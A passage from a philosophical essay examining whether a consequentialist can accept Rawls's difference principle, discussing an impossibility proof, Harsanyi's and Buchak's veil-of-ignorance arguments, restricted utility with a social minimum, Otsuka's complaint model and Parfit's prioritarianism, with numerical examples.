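- Pigou-Dalton transfer: taking something from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off person does not make things worse, as long as the first person does not end up below the second.
- Replication invariance: if X is at least as good as Y, this remains true when we replace every person in both with the same number of identical people.
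- Minimal non-aggregation: there is some gain to a poor worst-off person that makes up for some smaller loss to each of the richest people, however many of them there are.
- Minimal aggregation: in a population of at least one size, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough.

No ranking meets all six. Numbers make the proof easier to follow. Suppose that a gain of 1 to a very poor person makes up for a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of rich people, as non-aggregation might say. Suppose also that a loss of 1 to the worst-off person in a group of ten is acceptable if the other nine gain 10 each, as aggregation might say. The argument then has five steps:

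1. Start with one person at 5 and nine people at 50. Lower the one to 4 and raise the nine to 60. By minimal aggregation, the new society is at least as good as the old one.
2. Replace each person in both societies with 200 identical people. By replication invariance, 200 people at 4 and 1,800 at 60 are at least as good as 200 people at 5 and 1,800 at 50.
3. Raise one of the 200 poor people from 4 to 5, and lower each of the 1,800 rich people by 0.1. By minimal non-aggregation, this does not make things worse.
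4. Share that person's gain equally among all 200 poor people, so that each has 4.005. By the transfer condition, this does not make things worse either.
5. Carry out the third and fourth steps 101 times in all. The poor people end up at 4.505 and the rich people at 49.9.

By transitivity, this last society is at least as good as the one with 200 people at 5 and 1,800 at 50. But everyone in it is worse off, so it is worse by weak Pareto. The same contradiction arises however small the loss to the worst-off person in the first step and however large the gains to the others, because we can always use more copies and more rounds.

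So anyone who accepts the first four conditions has to reject one of the last two. If she keeps non-aggregation, she has to accept maximin and its verdict in the country of fifty million. If she rejects non-aggregation, she has to let the worst-off person suffer a real loss whenever enough rich people each gain a tiny amount. Leximin has the first problem. Utilitarianism has the second, and so does prioritarianism, which gives extra but finite weight to the worse off, because enough tiny gains add up to more than any one person's weighted loss.

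Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, show that a ranking can avoid both problems if it gives up replication invariance. They describe a rule that gives the best-off person's level a weight of 1, the next person's 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst off. Each person has more weight than all the better-off people combined, but not infinitely more. Under this rule (3, 10) is better than (5, 5), by 16 to 15. If we double the population, however, the ranking reverses, and (5, 5, 5, 5) is better than (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Two identical countries could therefore each be right to choose a policy that would be wrong if they merged. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance too plausible to abandon.

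Sakamoto is more willing to give it up, but finds that rules like this one still neglect the majority in large populations. In one of his examples, a gentler version of the rule ranks a million people at 100 above one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 at 300. He suggests a different rule, which takes the average level of well-being, subtracts a penalty for everyone below a poverty line, and adjusts the penalty to the size of the population. This rule satisfies both conditions if "enough people gain" means a large enough proportion of the population, not a fixed number. But Sakamoto admits that it can permit a great sacrifice by one person for the sake of everyone else. With the settings he tries, the rule favours one person falling from 0 to −100 if everyone else rises from 100 to 200.

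A consequentialist who wants to keep Rawls's principle has to accept maximin, which can favor large losses to many people for a tiny gain to the worst off. She might add, as Rawls would, that such cases do not arise in a just society. The theorem does assume that a ranking covers every possible distribution, including ones that no real institutions would produce. But the societies in the proof are fairly ordinary, and a government could face any one of the choices in it. It is unlikely to face all of them in a row, but a ranking of outcomes has to be consistent whether or not it does.

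## Would people who did not know their place in society choose the difference principle?

Anyone who accepts maximin, including what it implies about the country of fifty million, needs a strong reason for it. Rawls's reason is that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the difference principle. Although this reason appeals to an agreement, a consequentialist could use the reasoning behind the choice as an argument about which distributions are best, if that reasoning did lead to the difference principle. The people in the original position do not think about fairness when they choose. As Scanlon describes them, they feel neither sympathy nor envy, and each wants as large a bundle of primary goods as possible. They compare principles by what they expect to get from them, so each reasons like a consequentialist who has only one person to care about and does not know who that person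 is.

Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment before Rawls did, and he thought it led to utilitarianism.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi starts by distinguishing preferences from moral judgments. A rich man may prefer capitalism to socialism because he knows he would be a minor official under socialism. Nobody would call this a moral judgment. Harsanyi thinks it would become one if the man chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either.

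Harsanyi proposed this model in 1953 and 1955. (It is separate from his aggregation theorem, which does not need a veil.) He assumes that the chooser has the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n people in society, and that she maximizes expected utility. The value of a society to her is then

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

which is the average utility of its members. Society A, at (10, 40), is worth 25 to her, and Society B, at (9, 80), is worth 44.5. She would choose B even if its worse-off group had nothing at all, since its average would still be 40.

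The chooser has to imagine living other people's lives with their tastes rather than her own. To judge whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, she has to ask whether the students like fish. Rawls doubted that anyone can compare different people's well-being reliably enough for a theory of justice. Harsanyi replied that we make such comparisons whenever we decide which friend needs our help more. He also thought they had a clear meaning, because the same psychological laws govern everybody's preferences. If I had your biology and history, I would presumably have your preferences, so comparing your well-being with mine is like comparing my own well-being in two different situations.

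### Rawls's case for caution

Harsanyi took Rawls's choosers to be using maximin as a decision rule, and he thought the rule absurd. Suppose a woman in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. Under maximin, she must stay in New York because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is and however much she wants the job. By the same rule, she could never cross a street or get married.

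Rawls agreed that people should not live like this. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that Rawls did not even require people in the original position to rely on maximin. He thought that the rule made sense in special circumstances, and that the original position came close to them. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, lists his three conditions, which are roughly these:

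1. The choosers cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.
2. They have little reason to care about gains above the level that maximin guarantees them.
3. Every other option could leave them well below that level.

Rawls had several reasons for the first condition. He thought that probabilities should rest on evidence, and the choosers have no evidence about who they are. He accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if they had to use any, but he did not think they had to. The veil is also meant to hide people's places in society, and Rawls did not want the choosers to estimate what it hides. Finally, they have to justify their choice to other people, including their descendants, and he thought this would be easier if they had not gambled on an assumption of equal chances.

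Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If you choose the first, you are treating her chance of winning as at least one half, whether or not you think in such terms. In the same way, someone who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to end up at the bottom. In the example of A and B, a chooser who maximizes expected utility prefers A only if she puts her chance of being in the worse-off group above 40 in 41, or about 98 percent. Harsanyi saw no justification for such a number. He thought everyone except the worst off would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had voted on that basis.

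This argument is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on axioms of rational choice that many people violate. People commonly prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, so they do not behave as if they had settled on definite probabilities. In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) says this preference seems reasonable and argues that choosers who had it would favor a form of egalitarianism that differs from both Harsanyi's view and Rawls's.

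Harsanyi gives a better reply in a footnote. He says the equal chances can express the moral principle that everybody's interests have the same weight, rather than an estimate of anything. Rawls's demand for evidence then does not apply, since nobody needs evidence about who she is to give everyone equal weight. However, the principle does not by itself imply that the chooser should maximize the average. That follows from the other assumption, that she maximizes expected utility.

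Even without probabilities, the second and third conditions do not fit the choice between A and B. The 9 in B is hardly "well below" the 10 in A, and a chooser who might have 80 instead of 40 has an obvious reason to care which she gets. The conditions fit Society C much better, where the government bans a minority religion. A chooser might turn out to belong to that religion, and she may reasonably think that no income would make up for the ban. They also fit a society at (1, 90), if level 1 is something like slavery. Rawls's case for maximin is therefore a stronger argument for equal liberty and a decent minimum than for the difference principle. As Buchak notes, he relies mainly on the second condition when he compares the difference principle with rivals that also protect the basic liberties. That is the condition a chooser who might have 80 is most likely to reject.

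### Could people keep the agreement?

Rawls has another argument, which does not depend on probabilities. The choosers are making an agreement that will bind them for life, and they cannot agree to terms they might be unable to honor. He uses the term "strains of commitment" for the difficulty of living with an agreement that has turned out badly. According to Scanlon, the choosers look for principles that will be both rational and psychologically possible to follow. They also want people who grow up under those principles to acquire a sense of justice that supports the principles.

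Rawls thinks utilitarianism fails because people at the bottom would have to accept less throughout their lives whenever others, who already have more, would gain more than those at the bottom lose. He thinks this demands an extreme degree of sympathy. The better off also give something up under the difference principle, since they could have had more under utilitarianism. But Rawls says they are still the more fortunate group, and insofar as they judge their situation by comparison with others, they give up less.

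Buchak accepts that the worse off have more to complain about, but she thinks this is a matter of degree. People near the top may not much mind having 20 units less so that people at the bottom can have 10 more, but they might find it very hard to accept 2,000 less for the same purpose. In Society A the better-off group gives up 40 units per head to spare the worse-off group a loss of one. It is not obvious that someone with 9 in Society B would find it harder to keep the agreement than someone with 40 in Society A. The argument is much more convincing against slavery or religious persecution, where we could hardly expect the victims to cooperate at all.

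A consequentialist can count these strains among the outcomes, because a society won't achieve its intended distribution if people stop cooperating. Suppose Society B might break down and leave everyone at 5. Harsanyi's chooser would then prefer A if she thought the chance of a breakdown was more than about 49 percent. Rawls, however, holds that the choosers cannot agree in good faith to a principle they might be unable to keep, however good its expected results. He therefore limits what the choosers can agree to, in addition to having them calculate what they will get, and it is harder to see how the value of outcomes could replace that limit.

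### Buchak's middle position

Rawls also objected to Harsanyi's use of people's choices between gambles to measure utility. He thought that such choices reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these choices show how much people want things. Someone who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 must value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5.

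Buchak thinks that two people can want the same things equally strongly, agree about the probabilities, and still reasonably differ about whether to gamble. They differ in how willing they are to make the bad possibilities worse in order to make the good ones better. She represents this with a risk function r. For a gamble with two possible outcomes,

value = worst outcome + r(chance of doing better) × gain

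The worst outcome counts in full because the chooser will get at least that much whatever happens. The possible gain above it is multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the gain. The function r must be 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it must never fall as p rises, but people can differ within these limits. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a chance of one half counts for only a quarter.

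If the two groups are the same size and a person has an equal chance of being anyone, the chance of being in the better-off group is one half. The value of A is then 10 + r(1/2) × 30, and the value of B is 9 + r(1/2) × 71.

| Chooser | r(1/2) | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's chooser | 0.5 | 25 | 44.5 | B |
| Cautious | 0.25 | 17.5 | 26.75 | B |
| Extremely cautious | 0.01 | 10.3 | 9.71 | A |
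| Follows maximin | 0 | 10 | 9 | A |

The choice changes at r(1/2) = 1/41, or about 0.024. Someone more cautious than that would turn down a coin toss between gaining 40 units of well-being and losing one.

When there are more than two outcomes, the formula adds a term for each further step up. In one of Buchak's examples, a man has a safe, boring job with a utility of 4 and could move to a risky new company. If he moves, he has a 20 percent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. The expected utility of moving is 4.01, so Harsanyi would tell him to move. If he squares the probability of reaching each level, he gets 1 for certain, plus 0.8² × 3 for the chance of reaching at least 4, 0.3² × 2 for the chance of reaching at least 6, and 0.01² × 1 for the chance of reaching 7. The total is about 3.1, which is less than 4, so he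 should stay.

If reasonable people have different risk functions, the choosers behind the veil need some way to settle on one. Buchak draws on how we take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle extremely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks you might reasonably use heat on your own shoulder, but should give your acquaintance ice if you don't know how he feels about risk. She concludes that when we choose for a stranger, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This excludes maximin, because Buchak thinks that a person who never drives because she might have an accident is consistent but not reasonable.

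The view of justice that follows is "relative prioritarianism". Everybody's interests count, but they count for more the lower a person ranks in society. With r(1/2) at 0.25, for example, the worse-off group has three times the weight of the better-off group. Ordinary prioritarianism also favors the worse off, but a person's weight depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms. If a man stayed at level 10 while everyone else became richer, and so fell from the middle of society to the bottom, his interests would gain weight on Buchak's view but not on the prioritarian one. She thinks people with less have a stronger claim to an explanation of why society did not choose something better for them. She does not think inequality is bad in itself.

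Relative prioritarianism ranks distributions, so it can be part of a consequentialist theory, and Buchak allows that a principle of equal liberty might come before it. But it probably won't lead a consequentialist to Rawls's difference principle. For A to rank higher, a reasonable person would have to be willing to refuse the coin toss between gaining 40 and losing one, and someone who refused it seems much more like the woman who never drives than the man who stays in his boring job.

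Her argument also has critics on both sides. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls her version of the equal-chance assumption untenable. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when society faces uncertainty, her use of the veil leads to some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals and some that are certain to produce worse distributions. The second result is a serious problem for a view meant to determine which distributions are better.

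### Rejecting the difference principle without probabilities

Gustafsson argues that people in the original position would reject the difference principle even if they had no idea of their chances of being any particular person. He still lets them consider real risks, with known odds, that their society may face after the veil has lifted, because they need to know how a principle of justice would handle those risks.

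Suppose Alice and Bob can have 2 each, or society can toss a coin that gives one of them 5 and the other 1. If the difference principle is applied to final outcomes, it requires giving them 2 each, because the toss is sure to leave one of them with 1. But the toss gives each of them an expected 3. A chooser therefore knows, without knowing how likely she is to be Alice or Bob, that the principle would be against her interests here in either case.

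The same conflict arose in the earlier coin toss between 10 and 2. There, a consequentialist could answer that nobody would actually get the expected amount. As Gustafsson points out, the choosers behind the veil cannot give this answer. They are trying to advance their own interests and do not mind an unequal result in itself. This version of the difference principle is therefore harder to defend through the contract than by appealing directly to the value of outcomes.

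Rawls preferred a version that maximizes the lowest expected level of well-being, so it permits the coin toss. Gustafsson objects to this version with a case in which society makes two decisions.

Society first chooses between giving Alice and Bob 4 each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. After the toss, it can keep the result or change its institutions so that both have 3. Before the toss, each of them expects 5 if society keeps the result, so the difference principle seems to recommend tossing the coin. But after the toss one of them has 1, so the principle recommends the change. Both end up with 3, although they could have had 4. A society that foresees this will choose the 4 at the start. Yet Alice and Bob would each have expected 5 instead of 4 under a principle that recommended tossing the coin and keeping the result.

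One could try to avoid this by judging every later decision from a single fixed moment. If that moment is before the toss, society should keep to its original plan. Gustafsson replies that there is no good reason to choose one moment over another. A society rarely has an exact founding date, and people born centuries later have no reason to care what their prospects were when it was founded. If each generation used its own moment, overlapping generations could get contradictory instructions. The choosers also do not know when they live, so they cannot pick a moment that suits them.

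Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, object that this argument begs the question in favor of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. Another reply, *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021), calls Gustafsson's cases contrived.

The first objection is hard to apply to the simple coin toss, where Alice and Bob would each choose the gamble for themselves and nobody needs to add up their gains. But the cases do not settle which principle to choose for a whole society, because a principle can be bad for everybody in one situation and still be the best available overall. Gustafsson says that the choosers would prefer a principle just like the difference principle except that it allowed the coin toss. They probably would, if they could write exceptions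 for single cases into a constitution. But Rawls wanted them to choose general principles, so they would have to know how often such cases arise and how the alternatives work in other cases. Gustafsson does show that the difference principle is not always in the interests of the people meant to choose it. This is awkward for Rawls, who presents the choice as one that self-interested people would make.

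### Is Rawls committed to utilitarianism?

The economist Kenneth Arrow criticized Rawls in 1973 on grounds close to Harsanyi's. Eyal reconstructs the argument they share with several others as follows. Each person in the original position represents somebody whose place in society she does not know. She should vote for the arrangement that gives this person the best prospects, which is the one with the highest expected social utility. Everyone will therefore vote for that arrangement.

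Eyal concludes that Rawls may be a utilitarian without being a consequentialist. On Rawls's view, institutions should follow what the choosers decide because it is a fair decision between free and equal people, not because following it makes the world better. This part of the theory is not consequentialist. But if the choosers decide to maximize utility, Rawls's theory requires institutions to maximize it.

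Eyal considers three objections. The first is that Rawls's choosers refuse to sacrifice anyone for the sake of total utility, since they choose maximin and protect individual liberty. Eyal answers that they choose this way mainly because they are averse to risk or uncertainty. If the people they represent share that aversion, a full account of those people's utility should include it. If they don't, a faithful representative should not act on it, just as a good oncologist would not prescribe extremely unpleasant chemotherapy merely to slightly lower the risk of a bad death, unless the patient wanted her to.

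The second objection is that the choosers give special importance to people's "higher-order" interests in preserving their two moral powers. Eyal replies that the choosers do so because these interests are especially strong, and satisfying them is especially good for the people who have them. Protecting these interests therefore promotes those people's good.

The third objection concerns publicity, the requirement that principles of justice still work when everyone knows about them. It rules out policies that would increase utility only by deceiving people. Eyal thinks a utilitarian can accept this requirement, because Rawls values publicity for the stability it brings, and stability lets citizens enjoy the benefits of their institutions for longer.

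The reply about publicity is plausible, but the reply about sacrifice has two problems. First, as Gustafsson notes, Rawls denied that his argument assumes any special aversion to risk, and agreed that it would be weak if it did. Second, it is unclear whether satisfying such an aversion would add much utility. Once the veil has lifted, the better-off group in Society A is at 40 and would have been at 80 in Society B. Their representatives' cautious vote does not make them any better off. For A to have the higher total, satisfying the aversion would have to be worth 39 units to each pair of people, one from each group.

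If Eyal defined "utility" broadly enough to cover whatever the choosers care about, almost any decision they made would count as maximizing it. We would then learn as little from calling Rawls a utilitarian as from ranking outcomes to match a theory we have already accepted. The argument also relies on expected utility, which requires probabilities that Rawls's choosers do not have.

Even if Eyal is right, the result would not be a consequentialist restatement of Rawls. Its principles would be utilitarian, and the reason for them would have nothing to do with how good the outcomes are. Eyal acknowledges that Rawls's strict priorities would be hard to keep. Hardly anyone would choose the certain failure of all her other plans over a small risk of minor harm to her higher-order interests. If those interests matter only because people care about them so much, they should have great weight in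 the calculation but not lexical priority.

### What people choose in experiments

Researchers have put people into situations somewhat like the original position. In the best-known experiments, described in *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to discuss several principles for distributing income and agree unanimously on one. Each student then drew a place in an income distribution at random and was paid accordingly, so a group's choice affected what its members could earn. More than three quarters of the groups chose to maximize average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle.

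Buchak discusses a study by the health economist Eric Nord in which people judging distributions of health gave the interests of the worst off roughly five times as much weight as those of the best off. Most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak's theory can explain this, since it requires people to be more cautious for strangers than for themselves. Such results count against Harsanyi if he means to describe how people judge distributions, because his model gives everyone the same weight. But they do not bring us very close to Rawls, because with two groups of equal size, a weight of five to one corresponds to an r(1/2) of one sixth, and Society B still wins by about 20.8 to 15.

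None of these experiments reproduces the original position. The students knew their own religion, talents and values, and those who drew a low place lost a little money rather than their prospects in life. More importantly, Rawls is not predicting what people would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the principles follow from our convictions about fairness, their justification does not depend on whether we actually accept them. A unanimous vote for a guaranteed minimum could reflect good reasoning, fear of a bad draw or a wish to finish the experiment quickly.

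Experiments are more relevant where Rawls's argument depends on psychology. Whether people can live with an agreement that has gone badly for them, and whether institutions built on the difference principle would win their loyalty, are partly factual questions. To test the strains of commitment, researchers would have to follow the people who ended up worst off and see whether they kept cooperating, because the original vote would be much weaker evidence.

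## Can a compromise between the worst off and total welfare be defended?

Most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments voted to maximize average income above a guaranteed minimum. Rawls considers a similar view the "strongest rival" to his own. It keeps equal liberty and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with a requirement to maximize average utility, as long as everyone has a suitable minimum. Rawls calls this restricted utility. It is an example of what he calls a "mixed conception", a theory that keeps his principle of equal liberty but replaces all or part of the second principle with another standard, such as utility.

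A consequentialist might like this compromise because it lets her put the basic liberties first, as Rawls does, without having to impoverish fifty million people to give one person a small gain. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls admits that mixed conceptions are "much more difficult to argue against" than utilitarianism, because his strong arguments from liberty no longer apply. He suspects that many people who call themselves utilitarians really hold a mixed view, since they take for granted a constitution that protects basic freedoms. He also says that his aim of constructing an alternative to classical utilitarianism "is achieved even if we finally accept a mixed conception".

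### The level of the minimum

Suppose the minimum is 8. Society A, at (10, 40), and Society B, at (9, 80), both meet it, so restricted utility selects B, which has the higher average (44.5 against 25). If the minimum is 9.5, B falls short and restricted utility selects A, as the difference principle requires. A minimum above 10 would exclude both societies, and the principle would need a further rule. The choice therefore depends on where the minimum is set, and the instruction to maximize the average does not help to set it.

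Rawls makes this his main objection in *A Theory of Justice*. Suppose a voter sets the minimum at 9.5 and so chooses A. Some years later the economy has doubled, and the choice is between (20, 80) and (18, 160). If she kept her old minimum, she would have to choose (18, 160). Instead she says that a richer country should have a higher minimum, such as 19, and chooses (20, 80). Both times she has chosen what the difference principle recommends. Rawls thinks such a person may be relying on the difference principle without knowing it. He admits that her choices might also fit some other standard, but until she can explain how she sets the minimum, we don't know what her conception of justice is.

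He has the same complaint about a rule that takes average utility and subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how far people are spread around the average. With two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, or 15 in A and 35.5 in B. Subtracting half of it leaves 17.5 for A and 26.75 for B, so B wins. Subtracting all of it leaves 10 and 9, the levels of the worse-off groups, so A wins. If we subtract twice the standard deviation, the rule ranks (10, 10) above (10, 40), although nobody is better off at (10, 10). Nothing in the rule justifies using one multiple rather than another.

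The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered Rawls in a 1986 article, *John Rawls and the Social Minimum*, by proposing a minimum based on need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* describes the general idea as a political community's duty to ensure that all its members can enjoy at least a minimally decent standard of living. A minimum of this kind does not rise just because the rich get richer. If 8 covers everyone's needs, Waldron's view selects B and later (18, 160), which clearly distinguishes it from the difference principle.

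Waldron starts from Rawls's own point about the strains of commitment. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* explains that people whose needs are met should be comfortable enough to comply with their society's rules. According to Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum*, Waldron objects that Rawls never explained why people would need the higher minimum that the difference principle provides.

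Rawls accepted much of this. He wrote that Waldron's account showed "my claim in *Theory* is mistaken", referring to his suggestion that supporters of restricted utility might be using the difference principle without noticing. The encyclopedia entry *Social minimum* (2015) reports that he also came to endorse a principle that citizens' basic needs must be met before even the principle of equal liberty applies. He and Waldron therefore agree that society must meet basic needs, but disagree about whether justice requires anything more for the poorest.

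A minimum based on need is still vague. Rawls notes that it depends partly on how wealthy the society is. Inequality can also raise the minimum, because poor people need more money for the same housing when rich people bid up its price. Political principles are often vague, but the vagueness matters here if people have to decide whether 9 is enough.

### Resentment and withdrawal

Rawls still thought a minimum based on need was too low. In *Justice as Fairness* he distinguishes two ways people may be unable to keep the agreement. They may become resentful and ready for violence, and he grants that a minimum covering their needs will prevent this. Or they may grow "withdrawn and cynical", obeying the law without regarding the society's principles as their own. To prevent that, he says, they must be able to see how other people's greater advantages work to their own good.

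It is not clear why someone at 9 in Society B would withdraw if someone at 10 in Society A would not. Rawls allows that the two minimums may be much the same in practice, so the amount cannot be what matters most to him. The societies differ in the explanation people at the bottom could get. Those in A know that no available economy would have given anybody at the bottom more, while those in B know that society could have avoided their last unit of loss and chose not to because others would gain.

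This may well affect how people feel about their society, but Rawls gives no evidence that it does. A consequentialist can count withdrawal as a bad result wherever it occurs. She would then have this reason to prefer A to B only in a society where the poor lose interest in public life, not in one where they are content with a decent income.

Rawls also thinks restricted utility relies on the wrong kind of motive, sympathy. The difference principle relies on people's readiness to respond in kind to those who have benefited them, which he considers much stronger. He expects the better off to cause more trouble under the difference principle, since they could gain by renegotiating it and often have the power to do so.

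Rawls bases his answer to them partly on trust, which he illustrates with a borrowed example about a chain of doughnut shops. The company could bargain with each shop separately and take more from the successful ones, or it could take the same fixed percentage from all of them. A fixed percentage prevents suspicion and endless haggling, so it may serve the company better in the end. Rawls uses the example in discussing the basic liberties, but he thinks the difference principle also builds trust, because the better off publicly give up trying to gain at the expense of people below them. However, this hardly favors the difference principle over restricted utility, since citizens can more easily check whether everybody receives a published minimum than whether some other tax system would have left the poorest better off.

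Rawls's argument about measurement is stronger. Maximizing average utility requires a measure of utility that citizens can accept, and the obvious measures have odd results. One proposal gives each person a score of 0 in the worst situation possible for them and 1 in the best. Suppose a bicycle would satisfy one man completely, while a woman who longs to travel the world would hardly notice it. The bicycle takes him from 0 to 1 and her from 0 to perhaps 0.05, so on this scale he has a far stronger claim to it. A government could also raise average utility on this scale by educating children to want very little. Rawls concludes that choosing a measure of utility is already a moral decision.

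A consequentialist could avoid the problem by averaging primary goods, but an extra dollar would then count as much for a millionaire as for a cleaner. If she wants the millionaire's dollar to count for less, she has to decide how much less. The difference principle never requires her to compare gains to people at different levels of primary goods.

### The argument from reciprocity

Rawls prefers the difference principle mainly because of what he calls a "deeper idea of reciprocity", which underlies his argument for stopping at Society A, where the two groups' interests begin to conflict. He argues that nobody deserves to be born with useful talents or into a helpful family, so institutions should let people profit from such luck only in ways that benefit everyone, including those who had less of it.

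Freeman (2024) takes this to mean that the difference principle is neither consequentialist nor maximizing. Comparing (10, 40) with (10, 60) tests this claim. Leximin favors (10, 60), but the extra 20 units don't help the worse-off group, so someone who thinks inequalities must benefit everybody might reject them. Pomona College interprets the difference principle this way. In a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that if two economies are equally good for the less advantaged, the one where the more advantaged have less is better. His earlier lexical version of the principle gives the opposite result.

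A consequentialist who follows the footnote has to say that one outcome can be worse than another even though it is worse for nobody. That is very hard to believe if she judges outcomes by how people fare. She will do better to keep leximin and accept that on this point she is restating the earlier Rawls.

Otsuka's objection that nothing makes A the natural first stop also applies to the deeper idea, since both groups profit from other people's talents and luck in B too. Nozick had earlier made a related complaint. Rawls considers it fair for the less talented to offer to cooperate on the condition that they get as much as possible. Nozick asked how this differs from the same offer made by the talented, which everyone would call outrageous.

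Part of Rawls's answer is that the talented have already been lucky. He says in *A Theory of Justice* that if society gives any weight to their further gains, it will "favor the more fortunate twice over". This is a persuasive reason to give their gains less weight, but a weaker reason to give them none, because lucky people still have some claim to concern and leximin itself counts their gains when the worst off are unaffected.

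Rawls found it "hard to imagine" a condition of reciprocity other than his own, but he did not claim to have shown that no other was possible. The philosopher Jeppe von Platz has since suggested several, including maximizing expected utility above a guaranteed minimum. He thinks an economy that does this, without poverty or unequal opportunity, offers everyone equal prospects that are as good as possible.

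Franken (2024), in *Can Democratic Equality Justify Capitalism?*, replies by imagining a society where everyone works and an economic council decides how to divide what they produce. The council calculates that average utility will be highest if it holds a lottery with equal chances for all, gives nearly everything to the winners, who will enjoy fantastic luxuries, and gives the losers just enough to meet their basic needs. Franken argues that the losers could not reasonably be expected to accept this, and that the rich winners would soon dominate them.

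The story relies on the unusual assumption that luxuries for a few people would produce more happiness than ordinary comforts for many. Restricted utility also protects the fair value of the political liberties, which should limit how far the winners can dominate. But Franken is right that an equal chance at the start does not settle whether people can accept what happens afterwards. The more they lose, the stronger their complaint. Someone who gets 9 instead of 10 has a much weaker complaint than someone who could have lived comfortably but gets only the bare necessities.

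### Otsuka's two answers

In his 2025 draft, Otsuka first uses the idea of reciprocity to argue against Rawls. People behind the veil of ignorance are equals, so the original position can serve as the equal starting point. If each has the same chance of being anyone, each expects more from B than from A, and the minimum protects them all from disaster. Everyone would choose restricted utility and could expect to gain from it. Rawls would object to the probabilities, but he concedes that a minimum stops restricted utility from exposing anyone to the worst possibilities, which removes one of his three reasons for caution.

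There are real agreements of this kind. Otsuka's *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation Among Equals* gives the example of a collective pension. People who are just starting work don't know how long they will live or how their investments will do, so it is rational for each to agree terms with others who don't know either. Unlike the parties in the original position, the members of a pension scheme really are ignorant when they join.

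Otsuka nevertheless rejects the argument for restricted utility. He thinks justice depends on what each person could say to each other person, which a choice behind the veil leaves out. Someone at 9 in Society B can complain that society made the people at 80 richer at her expense, even though they would already have had 40 in A, where she would have had only 10. Someone at 40 in A can complain of missing out on 80, but not of having less than others. Comparing complaints in pairs like this seems to favor the difference principle.

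It gets harder if different people are at the bottom in different economies. Suppose a country can specialize in software, which rewards mathematical skill, or in manufacturing, which rewards skill with one's hands. To adapt Otsuka's example to the numbers used here:

| Economy | Mechanics | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Software, following the difference principle (A) | 10 | 40 |
| Manufacturing, following restricted utility (B) | 80 | 9 |

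The mechanics at the bottom of A would have 70 more in B, while the programmers at the bottom of B would have only 31 more in A. By this measure, the worst-off people in A have the stronger complaint. But the worst off are poorer in B, and inequality is much greater there. In a case with less extreme numbers, Otsuka judges that the difference principle is favored on balance. He also accepts that restricted utility might win if the better-off group gained a great deal while the worse-off group lost very little, which is close to what happens in B. He therefore regards the difference principle as following from a more basic aim, which is to make the strongest complaint as weak as possible.

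A consequentialist cannot simply adopt this defense. The usual conditions for leximin include anonymity, but the strength of the mechanics' complaint depends on who occupies which position. If she drops anonymity to count such complaints, she loses the standard argument for leximin.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Restricted utility treats the minimum as enormously important and ignores distribution everywhere else. With a minimum of 9.5, it ranks (9.5, 80) above (30, 59), because the first total is half a unit larger. Most people who care about the badly off would prefer (30, 59). Prioritarianism avoids this by giving some extra weight to the worse off at every level.

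Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture published as Parfit (1995). He discusses a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one disabled child. Moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child, while moving to the city would benefit the disabled child, but by less. Many people think the parent has a strong reason to choose the city. Parfit points out that people could think this for two different reasons. They may want the children to be more equal, or they may think helping the worse-off child is more important.

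The two reasons differ when nobody gains from equality. Suppose a disaster reduced everyone in Society A to level 5. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say this would be better in one respect, although both groups would be worse off. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, calls this the levelling-down objection and considers it fatal to that view. A prioritarian avoids the objection because, on her view, a disaster that benefits nobody is not better in any way. She helps people at 10 because 10 is a low level, and she would have the same reason if nobody else existed.

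Prioritarianism also goes beyond the point, which utilitarians accept, that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The basic idea in Parfit's *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991) is that a gain in well-being itself matters less morally the better off the person already is. If a rich person and a poor person would benefit equally from a week's holiday, a utilitarian is indifferent about who gets it, but a prioritarian gives it to the poor person.

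We can write a family of prioritarian rules with one formula:

V = Σᵢ wᵢ^(1 − c) / (1 − c)

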